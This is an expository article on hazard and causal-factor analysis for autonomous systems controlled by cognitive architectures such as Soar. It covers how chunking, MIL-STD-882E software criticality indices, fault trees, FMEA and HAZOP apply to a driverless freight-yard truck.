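# Hazard and causal-factor analysis for autonomous systems controlled by cognitive architectures

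## Hazards, causal factors and cognitive architectures

In safety engineering, hazard analysis identifies which states of a machine could lead to harm, before the machine goes into service. Causal-factor analysis identifies what could cause those states. After an accident, investigators apply the same reasoning in reverse, from the loss to its causes. Engineers developed both methods for machines whose behaviour they had specified in the design, and later extended them to software with some difficulty.

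A cognitive architecture is a general-purpose program, modelled loosely on the human mind, that gives an agent memories, a repeating decision cycle and one or more ways of learning. The agent keeps beliefs and goals, chooses among actions as its situation changes, and may act differently later because of its experience. Researchers have run such agents on robots, in computer games and in military simulations. When one of them controls something that can hurt people, a safety engineer has to identify the hazards and their causal factors, as for any other system, but in this case the software is of an unfamiliar kind. The analysis therefore needs terms from both safety engineering and cognitive architectures.

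### Mishaps, hazards and causal factors

A mishap, or accident, is an unplanned event that causes a loss. *System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense standard usually cited as MIL-STD-882E, lists these losses as death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, and damage to the environment. It defines a hazard as any real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is broad enough to include a wet floor, a thunderstorm and a software bug. For software, it works better to define a hazard more narrowly, as a state of the system that leads to a mishap in some worst-case environment.

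If a robot carrying supplies around a hospital hits and injures a patient, the collision is the mishap. The hazard is the robot travelling too fast to stop within the range of its sensors. That state is harmless in an empty corridor but causes harm when a patient comes round the corner. Designers control the robot's speed but not where patients walk, so the analysis should focus on the robot's state.

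The standard defines a causal factor as one or more mechanisms that trigger a hazard. Most analysts also include conditions and design decisions, such as a dirty range sensor, a speed rule written for a wider corridor, or a manager's choice to skip the trial on the children's ward. A hazard usually has several causal factors, and they need not be faults in any one part.

A safety requirement turns the analysis into a constraint on the design, for example that the robot shall never exceed the speed from which it can stop within sensor range. The action that follows, which the Department of Defense calls a mitigation measure, eliminates the hazard or, where that is impossible, makes the mishap less severe or less likely. Risk is the combination of severity and probability. The Department reissued the standard with one change in September 2023. A briefing hosted by the National Defense Industrial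 Association (NDIA) describes a working group that will recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it in favour of a non-government standard, or replace parts of it.

### Software does what its design tells it to do

Engineers can estimate how often a bearing wears, a valve sticks or a relay corrodes, and fit a spare. Software does not wear out, so it has no comparable failure rate to estimate. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes software as the design of a machine separated from any physical machine. A general-purpose computer becomes an autopilot when an autopilot's instructions are loaded into it. If those instructions produce a dangerous command today, they would have produced it on the day of delivery given the same inputs and stored data, and so would every other copy in the fleet.

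Software hazards must therefore come from the design and, on Leveson's account, mostly from the requirements behind it. An autopilot expert decides what the autopilot should do and passes this on to a programmer who knows software but not autopilots, and information gets lost between them. A program can meet its requirements and still be unsafe if they specify something dangerous, if they omit something needed for safety, or if the program also does something that nobody specified. Leveson's example of an omission is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its requirements did not mention that the sensors in the landing legs could generate noise, or that the software should ignore them above forty metres. The software probably treated a spurious signal as touchdown and cut the engines during the descent. An F-18 fighter crashed after it entered an attitude that its engineers had assumed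 was impossible, and that its software therefore could not handle.

Leveson concludes that removing coding errors does little for safety. Her quantitative evidence comes from Robyn Lutz, who examined 387 errors that testers found in the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The hazardous errors arose most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Two spacecraft from one agency are limited evidence for such a general conclusion, though the accidents Leveson collects also support it.

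Her account of the Milstar satellite, also lost in 1999, shows a pattern that recurs with cognitive architectures. The data file for the rocket's upper stage contained a wrong constant. The inertial measurement software used the constant as designed and reported that the stage was not rolling. The flight control software steered according to that report. The stage tumbled, ran out of the propellant it needed to stabilize itself, and left the satellite in an orbit between 549 and 3,347 miles up instead of the intended 22,300. Neither program failed. The flight controller's process model, meaning its internal representation of the vehicle it controlled, was false, so it issued commands that would have been sensible only if the vehicle had been in a different state.

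The faulty part of the process model in the Milstar case was a single roll rate. In a cognitive architecture, the process model takes up a whole memory, and most of the program adds to that memory, reasons from it or acts on it.

### One pass through Soar's decision cycle

Soar is one of the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. Its development began in the early 1980s, and its code is open. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes an architecture as fixed infrastructure that does not depend on the task. According to the Soar manual, the architecture therefore cannot solve any problem on its own. Someone has to add knowledge, which a programmer would call the program.

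The knowledge takes the form of production rules, each with conditions and actions. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reprints a thermostat that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built from four such rules in 1972. The thermostat stops when the temperature is strictly between 70 and 72 degrees Fahrenheit. Below 32, it calls for repairs and turns on the electric heater. It turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 and the furnace is off, and turns the furnace off if the temperature is above 72 and the furnace is on. At 30 degrees with the furnace off, two rules match, and at exactly 70 degrees none does. An architecture needs a policy for both situations, and in Soar that policy is the decision cycle.

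The cycle begins with input, when Soar places sensor readings and anything it has retrieved from long-term storage in working memory, which holds the agent's current beliefs, goals and intermediate results. Soar then fires in parallel every rule whose conditions match the contents of working memory. Some rules only draw inferences. Laird gives the example of a rule that marks an object as close enough to pick up when it is no more than eight inches away.

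Other rules propose operators, which are candidate actions. These can be physical, such as driving forward, or internal, such as looking up the layout of a room. A proposal lasts only as long as its conditions hold. For example, if a rule proposes driving forward when the path is clear, Soar withdraws the proposal when an obstacle comes within range. Further rules attach preferences to the proposals, for instance that one is better than another, is unacceptable, or has a certain expected value.

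When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator. Rules for applying that operator then fire and change working memory, and these changes stay until something removes them. One change might be a motor command, which the output phase sends before the cycle starts again.

No single line of the program is equivalent to "drive forward now". The command results from proposal, preference and application rules, possibly written by different people, that combine at run time depending on the contents of working memory. The selection may also differ between runs, because Soar picks at random when the preferences rate several operators as equally good. In the manual's standard exercise, three blocks sit on a table and any of six possible moves may come first. A single successful test run therefore covers only one of the paths the agent could have taken.

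### Impasses, subgoals and the rules they leave behind

Soar reaches an impasse when the procedure cannot select an operator, or when the agent selects one it has no rules to carry out. Laird distinguishes three kinds of impasse. In the first, no rule proposes an operator. In the second, rules propose several operators and the preferences do not determine which to select. In the third, the same operator stays selected, either because the agent does not know how to apply it or because the action takes time in the world.

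Suppose the hospital robot is carrying a box to the pharmacy and reaches a junction. Rules propose turning left and turning right, and nothing favours either. Soar responds by creating a substate, called a subgoal in older Soar writing, to settle the choice. The substate is a separate workspace linked to the original situation, and the ordinary decision cycle runs inside it. The agent uses internal models of its operators to simulate each turn and finds that the left corridor leads to the pharmacy. It then adds a preference for turning left to the original state. The procedure can now choose, and Soar deletes the substate.

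This is also the moment at which Soar learns. The mechanism, chunking, works backwards from the result:

1. It finds the rule that created the new preference and the working-memory elements that this rule matched.
2. Elements that belonged to the original situation become conditions of a new rule.
3. Where an element existed only inside the substate, chunking goes back to the rule that made it and repeats the sorting, until it has nothing left to trace.
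4. The preference becomes the new rule's action, and Soar puts variables in place of particular names, so that the rule can match similar situations later.

In English, the resulting rule might be written as "if the robot is at a junction and the left corridor leads to its load's destination, prefer the left turn." The next time this situation arises, the rule fires along with the others, and the agent does not deliberate.

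The new rule's conditions include only what the reasoning in the substate consulted. If nothing in the substate checked whether the left corridor was full of patients, the rule contains no condition about patients. According to Laird, the current version of chunking produces rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. This guarantee is useful, but any gap in the reasoning carries over into the rule, and the rule also removes the pause in which more careful deliberation could have caught the gap. A rule can also omit something the reasoning did check. According to the Soar manual, tests for the absence of an element local to the substate do not carry over, which can make the rule too general.

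Soar does not form a chunk when a decision was based on numeric preferences, because the same reasoning might produce a different result another time. It also does not learn when a change in the world resolves the question before the agent does. In the manual's example, a child throws a block out of the window while the agent is still working out which block to move. But the Department of Defense's definition of software includes instructions, data and rules, so a chunk counts as new software under that definition, and it goes into use without anyone having reviewed it.

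Substates raise another problem, similar to what happened to Milstar. The manual describes an exploration robot that commits to a distant destination partly because its power reserves are good, but the reserves then fail. Earlier versions of Soar did not link the decision to the fact it depended on, so the agent carried on as though it had full power unless a programmer had foreseen the case. Soar now records which facts in the wider situation a substate's lasting conclusions depend on, and discards the whole substate when one of those facts changes. This does not protect conclusions stored in the top-level state, where the manual expects most lasting information to be when an agent works in a changing environment. The programmer still has to keep those conclusions up to date.

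### Other memories and other architectures

Soar can also learn by reinforcement. Some rules give an operator a number representing its expected reward, which Soar raises or lowers according to what happens next. Soar uses these numbers only when the other preferences leave the choice open. Laird points out that this benefits safety, because a developer can write rules that always rule out a collision and let learning tune the rest. Soar also has two memories for declarative knowledge. Semantic memory holds facts that the agent stores deliberately, such as a map of the building. Episodic memory holds experiences, as snapshots of the top-level state that Soar saves at the end of every decision.

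ACT-R, the other long-established architecture, serves mainly to model human behaviour. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, finds the two similar in outline but different in ways that matter here. ACT-R fires one rule at a time, chosen by how well it matches and by its learned utility, and its rules can examine only a small fixed set of buffers. It forms new rules by merging two that fired in succession, but a merged rule starts with low utility and must be relearned several times before it displaces the originals, whereas a Soar chunk is available immediately. Engineers of an ACT-R agent therefore have an interval in which a new rule exists but does not yet drive behaviour. Fan and Lan (2026) note in their review, *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, that the time ACT-R needs to retrieve a fact depends on the fact's activation. Because activation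 changes with use, retrieval time can change too, and a correct command can come too late.

In 2023 Sumers and colleagues extended the term "cognitive architecture" to agents that run on large language models. Their framework, CoALA, describes such an agent by its memories, its actions and its decision cycle. The memories are divided into working and long-term memory. Some actions affect the outside world, and others affect only the agent's memories. The decision cycle proposes, evaluates, selects and executes actions. Much of this resembles Soar, but there is a large difference in procedural memory, the store of knowledge about how to act. Soar keeps this knowledge in rules that a person can read, whereas a language agent keeps it in its code and the weights of its model. Sumers and colleagues concede that the model's billions of parameters are opaque and its outputs partly random, which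 makes the agent's behaviour hard to analyse or control.

Fan and Lan compared ten classic architectures with eight families of agent software and 42 more specialised systems. They found diagnosis, recovery and learning from failure in separate modern systems, but no reviewed system had Soar's complete chain from a specific kind of impasse, through a protected substate, to a compiled rule. An analysis that relies on that chain therefore does not apply to a language agent merely because Soar and the agent are described by the same term.

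*CogRec* (2025) instead keeps Soar and adds a language model. When its product-recommendation agent reaches an impasse, it sends a description of the problem to the model, and chunking stores the answer as a permanent rule. A poor recommendation does little harm, but the same arrangement would be more troubling in a machinery controller, because chunking builds a rule's conditions by tracing the reasoning behind a result, and it cannot trace reasoning inside a language model.

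### Three kinds of change

People use the word "adaptive" for agents that change in quite different ways, and a safety case depends on which one they mean.

With learning before deployment, developers freeze the result when the system ships. They may train a language model, let a Soar agent build up chunks in simulation, or run reinforcement learning for a million trials. Nobody wrote the result by hand, and it may be hard to read, but the deployed system is the same one the engineers tested.

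Learning in service continues after that point, through new chunks, adjusted reward estimates, facts added to semantic memory and fine-tuning of a deployed model. Sumers and colleagues define learning as writing to long-term memory. They consider writing to procedural memory much riskier than other writes, because it can easily introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. They also consider it risky for an agent to change its own procedures for learning and deciding, and in 2023 they knew of no language agent that did so. Their ranking is reasonable, but a false map entry can also send a robot down the wrong corridor, even when none of its rules have changed.

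Replanning changes a system's behaviour and the content of its working memory, but not its long-term memories. When the hospital robot finds a corridor blocked, it works out another route and takes it. The behaviour looks new to an observer, but the robot is following the rules the engineers analysed, and it would deliberate in the same way if the situation recurred. Replanning can still be hazardous, because the new route may pass through a ward that nobody considered.

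In Soar, an agent can learn new rules while replanning, even if no one decided that it should. If the agent plans inside a substate and the plan yields a result, chunking turns that result into a rule. Developers can switch chunking off, so an analyst needs to know whether they did.

### Four assumptions behind traditional software safety

Established software safety methods rely on four assumptions that are reasonable for a conventional flight computer but need checking for an agent like the one described above.

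Leveson adopts Matthew Jaffe's strict test of whether behaviour has been specified in advance. Requirements are complete if they are sufficient to distinguish the desired behaviour from that of any undesired program. Conventional projects often fail this test, as the Mars Polar Lander did. The test is even harder to meet for an agent that receives a goal and composes its own actions, because much of what it will do is not written in any document.

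Fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) all assume that the system divides into parts with known ways of failing, and analysts use them to work out what each part could do wrong. A production rule fires when its conditions match, so it has no failure comparable to a valve sticking open. Harm can come from several sound rules combined with one false belief. Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control, so it can explain them even when no part has failed.

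Hazard analysis assumes that the system in service is still the one the engineers analysed. This assumption failed for Milstar even without learning, because its testers had used default and simulated values and never the constants used in flight. An agent that learns in service differs from the analysed system by design, and the difference grows with experience.

In conventional software, an investigator can trace a fault to a requirement, a design decision or a line of code. This is only partly possible with Soar. The investigator can read the faulty rule and, if it is a chunk (a rule Soar learned), identify the reasoning that produced it. But that reasoning may have used earlier chunks, learned from situations the agent met months before, and no engineer decided on any of these chunks. If the system includes a language model, the investigator may be able to trace the fault only to a set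 of weights.

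## Deciding how much scrutiny the software needs

A large autonomous system contains hundreds of software functions, too many for any project to examine line by line. Safety standards therefore sort the functions by how much harm they could do, and require more analysis and testing of the more dangerous ones. The US Department of Defense calls the required set of tasks the level of rigor. The sorting works for a cognitive architecture much as it does for any other program, because it depends on what the software controls. Engineers run into difficulty later, when they try to carry out the tasks.

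### From severity to level of rigor

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers first rate how bad the mishap could be. A catastrophic mishap could kill or totally and permanently disable someone, do significant, irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical mishap could cause a permanent partial disability, send three or more people to hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal mishap could make someone miss a day of work or cost at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible.

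For hardware, the next step is to estimate how likely the mishap is. For software, the Department of Defense takes another route. It considers the failure probability of a single software function difficult to determine at best, and it rules out historical data as a basis because most software is specific to one application. Engineers instead assess how much control the software has over the hardware, and assign it to one of five software control categories:

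1. Autonomous: the software controls hardware that could cause harm, and nothing else can reliably detect a problem and intervene in time.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. This category also includes displays that require an operator to act immediately.
3. Redundant fault tolerant: the software issues commands that another control entity must complete, and each hazardous condition has several independent safeguards.
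4. Influential: the software gives operators safety-related information, but they do not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. No safety impact: the software neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information.

A matrix then combines the category with the severity to give a software criticality index.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
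|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the project must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2, it no longer has to analyse the code, and at index 3, it doesn't have to analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires no further safety work once safety engineers have confirmed the rating.

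The index measures how much work the software needs, so an index of 1 does not make a design unacceptable. But if a project leaves the index 1 tasks incomplete, it must record the software's contribution to system risk as high. The program manager then decides whether to fund the tasks or seek formal acceptance of the risk. A project can therefore field software that nobody can analyse, as long as someone with the authority accepts the high risk.

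### The version in force

The 2012 standard with its 2023 change was still in use in 2026. The Department of the Air Force (2026) cites that version throughout the rules it issued on 1 May for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre. A revision has been under discussion for some time. In the briefing *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. If the department decides to keep the standard, the Air Force will prepare a version F and then plan a version G.

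Guidance specific to AI has so far come mainly from the Department of Defense's testing offices. A manual that took effect on 9 December 2024 sets procedures for testing whether AI-enabled and autonomous systems work in the field, known as operational testing (Department of Defense, 2024). The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) covers testing during development. Projects still get their criticality index from MIL-STD-882E.

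Civil standards use a similar approach with different ratings. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has five levels, from A to E, based on the worst consequence of a failure. Software that could cause a catastrophic failure is normally level A. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has four integrity levels, from A up to D. Engineers set the level by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid it. If a vehicle has no driver, engineers can seldom assume that anyone could easily avoid the harm.

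The two approaches can also complement each other. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes how military projects could use the car standard, because MIL-STD-882E gives little detail on which mitigations suit each level of risk.

### What the tasks would examine in a collision-avoidance agent

For example, a Soar agent might decide when a driverless truck in a freight yard brakes and when it swerves. People walk through the yard, so a collision could kill someone, which makes the severity catastrophic. Nobody supervises the truck, and no other device could stop it in time, so the software is in category 1 and its criticality index is 1. The same agent would be level A under DO-178C, and probably level D under ISO 26262.

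The agent's knowledge comes from three sources. Engineers wrote some of its rules by hand, and Soar learned others through chunking. A neural network finds pedestrians in the camera images and puts their positions into working memory.

A US project can find the detailed tasks in the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). The agent makes some of these tasks difficult, including requirements tracing, code review and structural coverage.

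Requirements tracing, which applies at indexes 1 to 3, means developers must link safety-significant code to the requirements it implements. This lets them find unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement calls for. Tracing is feasible for the hand-written rules, although a single requirement, such as braking for pedestrians, depends on separate proposal, preference and application rules.

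No engineer wrote a requirement for any particular chunk, but developers can trace a chunk to the rules whose reasoning produced it, and through them to requirements. The chunk may also fire in situations that the original reasoning did not cover, and the trace does not establish that it is safe there. For the neural network, developers can trace requirements only to the network as a whole, because no individual weight implements a requirement.

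Detailed code walkthroughs are required only at index 1, where developers must also verify that every variable and functional statement in a safety-critical module has predefined behaviour. Reviewers can read hand-written Soar rules, but they cannot follow them from top to bottom like an ordinary program. The rules combine at run time, so the review has to cover groups of them.

Reviewers can read chunks too, since chunks are in the same language. But if the truck learns in service, the chunks do not exist at the time of the review, and nobody predefined their behaviour. Reviewers can check the program that multiplies the network's inputs by weights and find nothing wrong, yet the network may still fail to recognise a person carrying a ladder. In *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, Miller and Nagy regard code review of AI functions as impracticable.

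Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At index 3, the tests must execute every statement. Index 2 adds coverage of the conditions and decisions. Index 1 adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can by itself change the outcome of a decision. If a rule fires only when four conditions all hold, MC/DC takes five tests. All four conditions hold in one test, and a different condition fails in each of the other four while the rest hold.

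The team also needs to measure test coverage of the truck's own rules rather than of the Soar program itself, which treats those rules as input data. A test suite could in principle reach full coverage of the Soar program using rules for stacking blocks. Testing each of the truck's rules separately would still leave out their interactions. Twenty rules that can each match or not match give up to 2^20 combinations, about a million, in a single decision cycle.

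The team could cover chunks in the same way, but only by writing new tests after each one forms. For a simple neural network, structural coverage gives the team almost no information. The code that runs the network is mostly multiplication and addition with few branches, so processing a single photograph may execute every statement. The team also can't test every possible input. Even if each pixel is either black or white, there are 2^10,000 possible images of 100 by 100 pixels.

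The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities add two requirements that are awkward to apply to this agent. First, at indexes 1 and 2, developers must separate the most critical functions from less critical ones in the design. Soar's rules all read and write a common working memory, so a rule for choosing a parking bay could change something that a braking rule depends on. Second, at indexes 1 to 3, the project must fully retest any safety-significant function that has changed. On a strict reading, a truck that forms a chunk about braking in the morning would need retesting before it could work that afternoon.

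### Lowering the criticality

Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, reached a similar conclusion from work at two US Navy research centres. They think it is probably impossible to complete the index 1 tasks for an AI function that could cause a catastrophic mishap. Their argument covers AI and machine learning in general, and it is convincing for the truck's neural network but too broad for its hand-written rules. With chunking switched off, engineers could trace and review those rules and measure coverage of them, although the work would be slow.

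Nagy and Sivapragasam propose giving the AI function less control. They explore the idea with an invented system in which two robots walk to a recipient and deliver hazardous packages. The robots follow satellite navigation most of the way, then a neural network takes over for the final approach. Delivering a package to the wrong person would be a catastrophic mishap. They recommend moving such AI functions into category 3, where a catastrophic severity gives an index of 2 and the project no longer has to analyse the code.

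A single emergency brake on the truck would not achieve this. It might move the agent from category 1 to category 2, but the index for a catastrophic mishap is 1 in both. Category 3 requires something else to complete the agent's commands, as well as redundant and independent safeguards. The safeguards also affect the final risk assessment. In its guidance, the Department of Defense rates a software defect as high risk if no independent interlock remains to prevent a catastrophic mishap, serious if one interlock or human action remains, medium if two remain, and low if three remain.

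A human operator would be a weak safeguard for collision avoidance, because a person may not react in time. Even when there is time, the Department of the Air Force does not let its test centre rate a mishap as less likely than level C if a person is a major mitigation. It puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. Level C means "occasional" in MIL-STD-882E, and a catastrophic mishap at that level is still a high risk. But the "control entity" in the standard need not be a person, so a simple device that engineers can fully verify is a better candidate.

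Index 2 still requires the project to analyse requirements, architecture and design, and it is unclear what the design of a trained network is. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) sets out fourteen level-of-rigor tasks specifically for AI, spread over five stages of a project.

### Why test mileage cannot replace the analysis

A developer might propose to skip these tasks and run the truck until its record is good enough. The software's failure rate depends on how often the truck meets situations that the software handles badly. Suppose the probability of a failure is p in every hour, independent of the other hours. The probability of completing n hours without a failure is then (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small.

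The developer wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below p. The test must therefore be so long that a truck with a failure rate of p would have only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−pn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

For a rate of 10^-7 per hour, n is about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years on one truck. A hundred trucks running day and night would need 34 years. Civil aviation commonly uses a target of 10^-9 per flight hour for catastrophic failures, which would take a hundred times as long.

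These figures assume no failures. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 4.7/p hours in total, or 47 million, to support the same claim about the same software. If engineers fix the fault, the count strictly starts again because the software has changed.

Test conditions must also resemble those in service. Thirty million hours in an empty yard would reveal little about how the truck behaves around people. Simulation can supply the hours more cheaply, but at indexes 1 and 2 the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities require developers to validate simulations against actual hardware and data. To demonstrate a rate this low, the simulator would have to produce rare and dangerous situations about as often as the real yard does, and it is hard to show that it does.

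The calculation is not valid if the agent learns in service. A truck that forms one chunk a day never runs the same software for more than a day. The developer cannot simply add up the fleet's hours either, because each truck learns from its own experience and the trucks' software gradually diverges.

A developer could argue that the earlier hours should still count because chunking only stores conclusions the agent would have reached anyway. This is reasonable for a chunk that fires only where the original reasoning would have given the same answer. But some chunks are more general, so somebody would have to check each one, and the developer would have to analyse code again.

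### What the newer documents ask for

Engineers have also looked for evidence to replace the tasks that no longer work. In *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023), Carter and colleagues start with the problem that a function learned from data has no low-level requirements from which to write code, so DO-178C's tracing and design detail lose much of their meaning. Carter and colleagues cite a 2021 warning by the engineering society SAE that some AI techniques may be unable to meet all of the standard's objectives.

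To make up for the loss, Carter and colleagues propose two additions. Data assurance establishes that the training, validation and test data are correct, complete and representative of the conditions in which the system will operate. Learning assurance establishes that the trained model performs well on new inputs and behaves acceptably on inputs unlike its training data. For the truck's pedestrian detector, engineers would check whether the images include people crouching, people in dark clothing and people partly hidden by containers. This could be a lot of work, because one list of computer-vision hazards that Carter and colleagues use as an example has 1,469 entries.

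These additions suit the neural network better than the chunks, because a chunk comes from one episode of reasoning and there is no data set to examine. For reinforcement learning, Carter and colleagues suggest analysing the training scenarios instead of the data. Developers could do the same for chunks that an agent learns in simulation before deployment, but they do not choose the scenarios in which it learns chunks in service.

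Standards bodies have taken up the problem too, and their documents are at different stages:

- ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), deals with AI in cars. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through its application to an object detector.
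- ARP6983 is the planned aviation standard for machine learning. SAE has developed it jointly with the European body EUROCAE, which calls it ED-324. Carter and colleagues drew on a 2022 version, and it was still a draft in early 2025.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), relates AI to established functional safety standards. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them, and was in draft in 2025.
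- UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers autonomous products as a whole. It requires a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use.
- AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps engineers build a safety case for a machine-learning component. It runs from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, and ties each stage to the hazards of the whole system. It is published guidance, and no standards body has to approve its use.

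A safety case leaves engineers more freedom than a fixed list of tasks, because they can choose the evidence that suits each part of the system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for the UK's defence laboratory, provides template arguments, including one for a system in which a safety monitor checks a machine-learning component. Safety cases are harder to review, though, because deciding whether an argument is good enough takes more judgement than checking whether a team achieved MC/DC.

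In research for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues tried a related approach on a system that helps an aircraft line up with a runway. Their arguments rest on the "overarching properties", three properties that any approved system should have. The specified behaviour should be what people want, the implementation should match the specification, and anything extra in the implementation should do no unacceptable harm. The third property could be useful for chunks, which are additions that nobody specified. Engineers would still need a way to show that each chunk, or the learning mechanism in general, meets it.

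None of the five documents mentions cognitive architectures in its title or stated scope. Most concern machine learning, and UL 4600 is broad enough to cover almost any autonomous product. A team building the truck could apply the machine-learning guidance to the pedestrian detector and the older software tasks to the hand-written rules. For the chunks, the team would have to define its own tasks and persuade whoever approves the truck to accept them.

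## Fault trees, failure modes and guide words applied to a cognitive controller

Once a project knows how much scrutiny its software needs, its engineers have to find the hazards and their causes, and most start with an older method. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a hazard to its causes, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the failure of each part. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team asks, for each flow between parts, what would happen if it deviated from the design. The driverless freight-yard truck, with its Soar agent and neural network for spotting pedestrians, is a fair test of all three.

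### Backwards from the hazard

Engineers put one undesired event at the top of a fault tree and ask what could bring it about. They join the answers with logic gates: an AND gate if every cause beneath it is necessary, an OR gate if any one is enough. They then ask the same question about each cause, and stop at basic events, which they do not break down further. If the truck also has a laser scanner, a small tree for it might look like this:

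- The truck does not brake for a person ahead (OR)
  - Neither sensor reports the person (AND)
    - The camera and its network miss the person
    - The laser scanner misses the person
  - The agent has the person in working memory but does not choose to brake
  - The brakes do not respond

If the basic events are independent, engineers multiply probabilities through an AND gate and, when the numbers are small, add them through an OR gate:

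P ≈ (p_camera × p_scanner) + p_agent + p_brakes

Suppose each of two independent sensors misses one person in a thousand and the brakes fail in one encounter in 100,000. Together, the sensors and brakes contribute 0.000011 per encounter. The total also depends on p_agent, the agent's probability of failure. Production rules do not wear out as brake pads do, so nobody has a figure for p_agent.

Independence is also hard to defend. If heavy rain blinds both sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the chance that both miss the person rises about a hundredfold, from 0.000001 to 0.0001. Engineers know to look for such common causes in hardware, but nearly all the rules in a Soar agent have one too, because they read the same working memory. An outdated entry that places a person outside the truck's path would cause the rules for braking, forbidding swerves and sounding the horn to fail together, so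 the three rules would protect the person no better than one.

A fault tree is still useful without probabilities, and production rules suit it rather well. *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) reproduces Leveson's fault tree templates for statements in the programming language Ada. A simple template for a production rule would use an AND gate for firing wrongly, because all the rule's conditions must match, and an OR gate for failing to fire, because one missing condition is enough. An engineer can trace each condition back to the sensor or rule that should have supplied it, and continue until reaching a sensor reading or a badly written rule.

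This is slow but feasible for hand-written rules. Chunking can make the tree incomplete after the engineers have drawn it, because each new chunk can be a new cause of the top event.

### Forwards from the failure of each part

For an FMEA, engineers list the parts of the system and how each can fail, then work out how each failure affects every higher level of the system. Pumfrey refers to a bibliography of around 50 FMEA procedures and standards. Their main common feature, apart from working forwards, is that they start from the known failure modes of individual components.

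Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied FMEA to a car system that warns of a collision ahead and then brakes. They scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, for probability and for how hard it is to detect, and multiplied the scores into a risk priority number between 1 and 125. Three of their 21 rows, slightly shortened, are:

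| Part | Failure mode | Possible cause | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake system | Manual brake does not activate | Software defect in handling events or queues | 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 |
| Transmission | Downshift fails | Software defect or communication failure | 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 |
| Trust boundaries | Attacker poses as a measurement device | Encryption problem or security breach | 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 |

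Sulaman and colleagues warn that the score can be misleading. The attack gets only 15 because they thought it very unlikely, although it could cause a crash.

The causes column lists a software defect, alone or among other possible causes, in 17 of the 21 rows. This is a more basic difficulty, because software failure modes are hard to describe usefully. An engineer can list a valve's failure modes from experience, but the usual entry for software is just the function's name with "fails" or "erroneous" added. An FMEA of the truck's agent would be even less informative, because "fires when it should not" applies equally to every rule, and writing it 300 times would not help anyone identify which rule to worry about.

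Analysts can get around this by starting from hypothetical failures. In functional failure analysis, which Pumfrey treats as a separate technique although many people classify it as FMEA, the analyst asks what would happen if a function were absent, present when not needed, or incorrect. Pumfrey calls the "incorrect" category an awkward catch-all. These questions suit software much better than a parts list does, and they are close to the guide words of HAZOP.

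FMEA also covers only one failure at a time, which Sulaman and colleagues list among its general limitations. It would therefore miss harm that comes from several sound rules combined with one false belief.

### Guide words on each flow

The chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the mid-1960s for the design of new plants. A team of about six people, including the designers, the operators and at least one outside expert, works along the pipes on the plant drawing. For each pipe, they combine properties such as pressure and temperature with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Pumfrey gives an example from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz in which "no flow" into a reactor could happen because storage has run out of hydrocarbon. The reactor would lose its feed and polymer would form in the heat exchanger, so the team asks for a low-level alarm on the settling tank.

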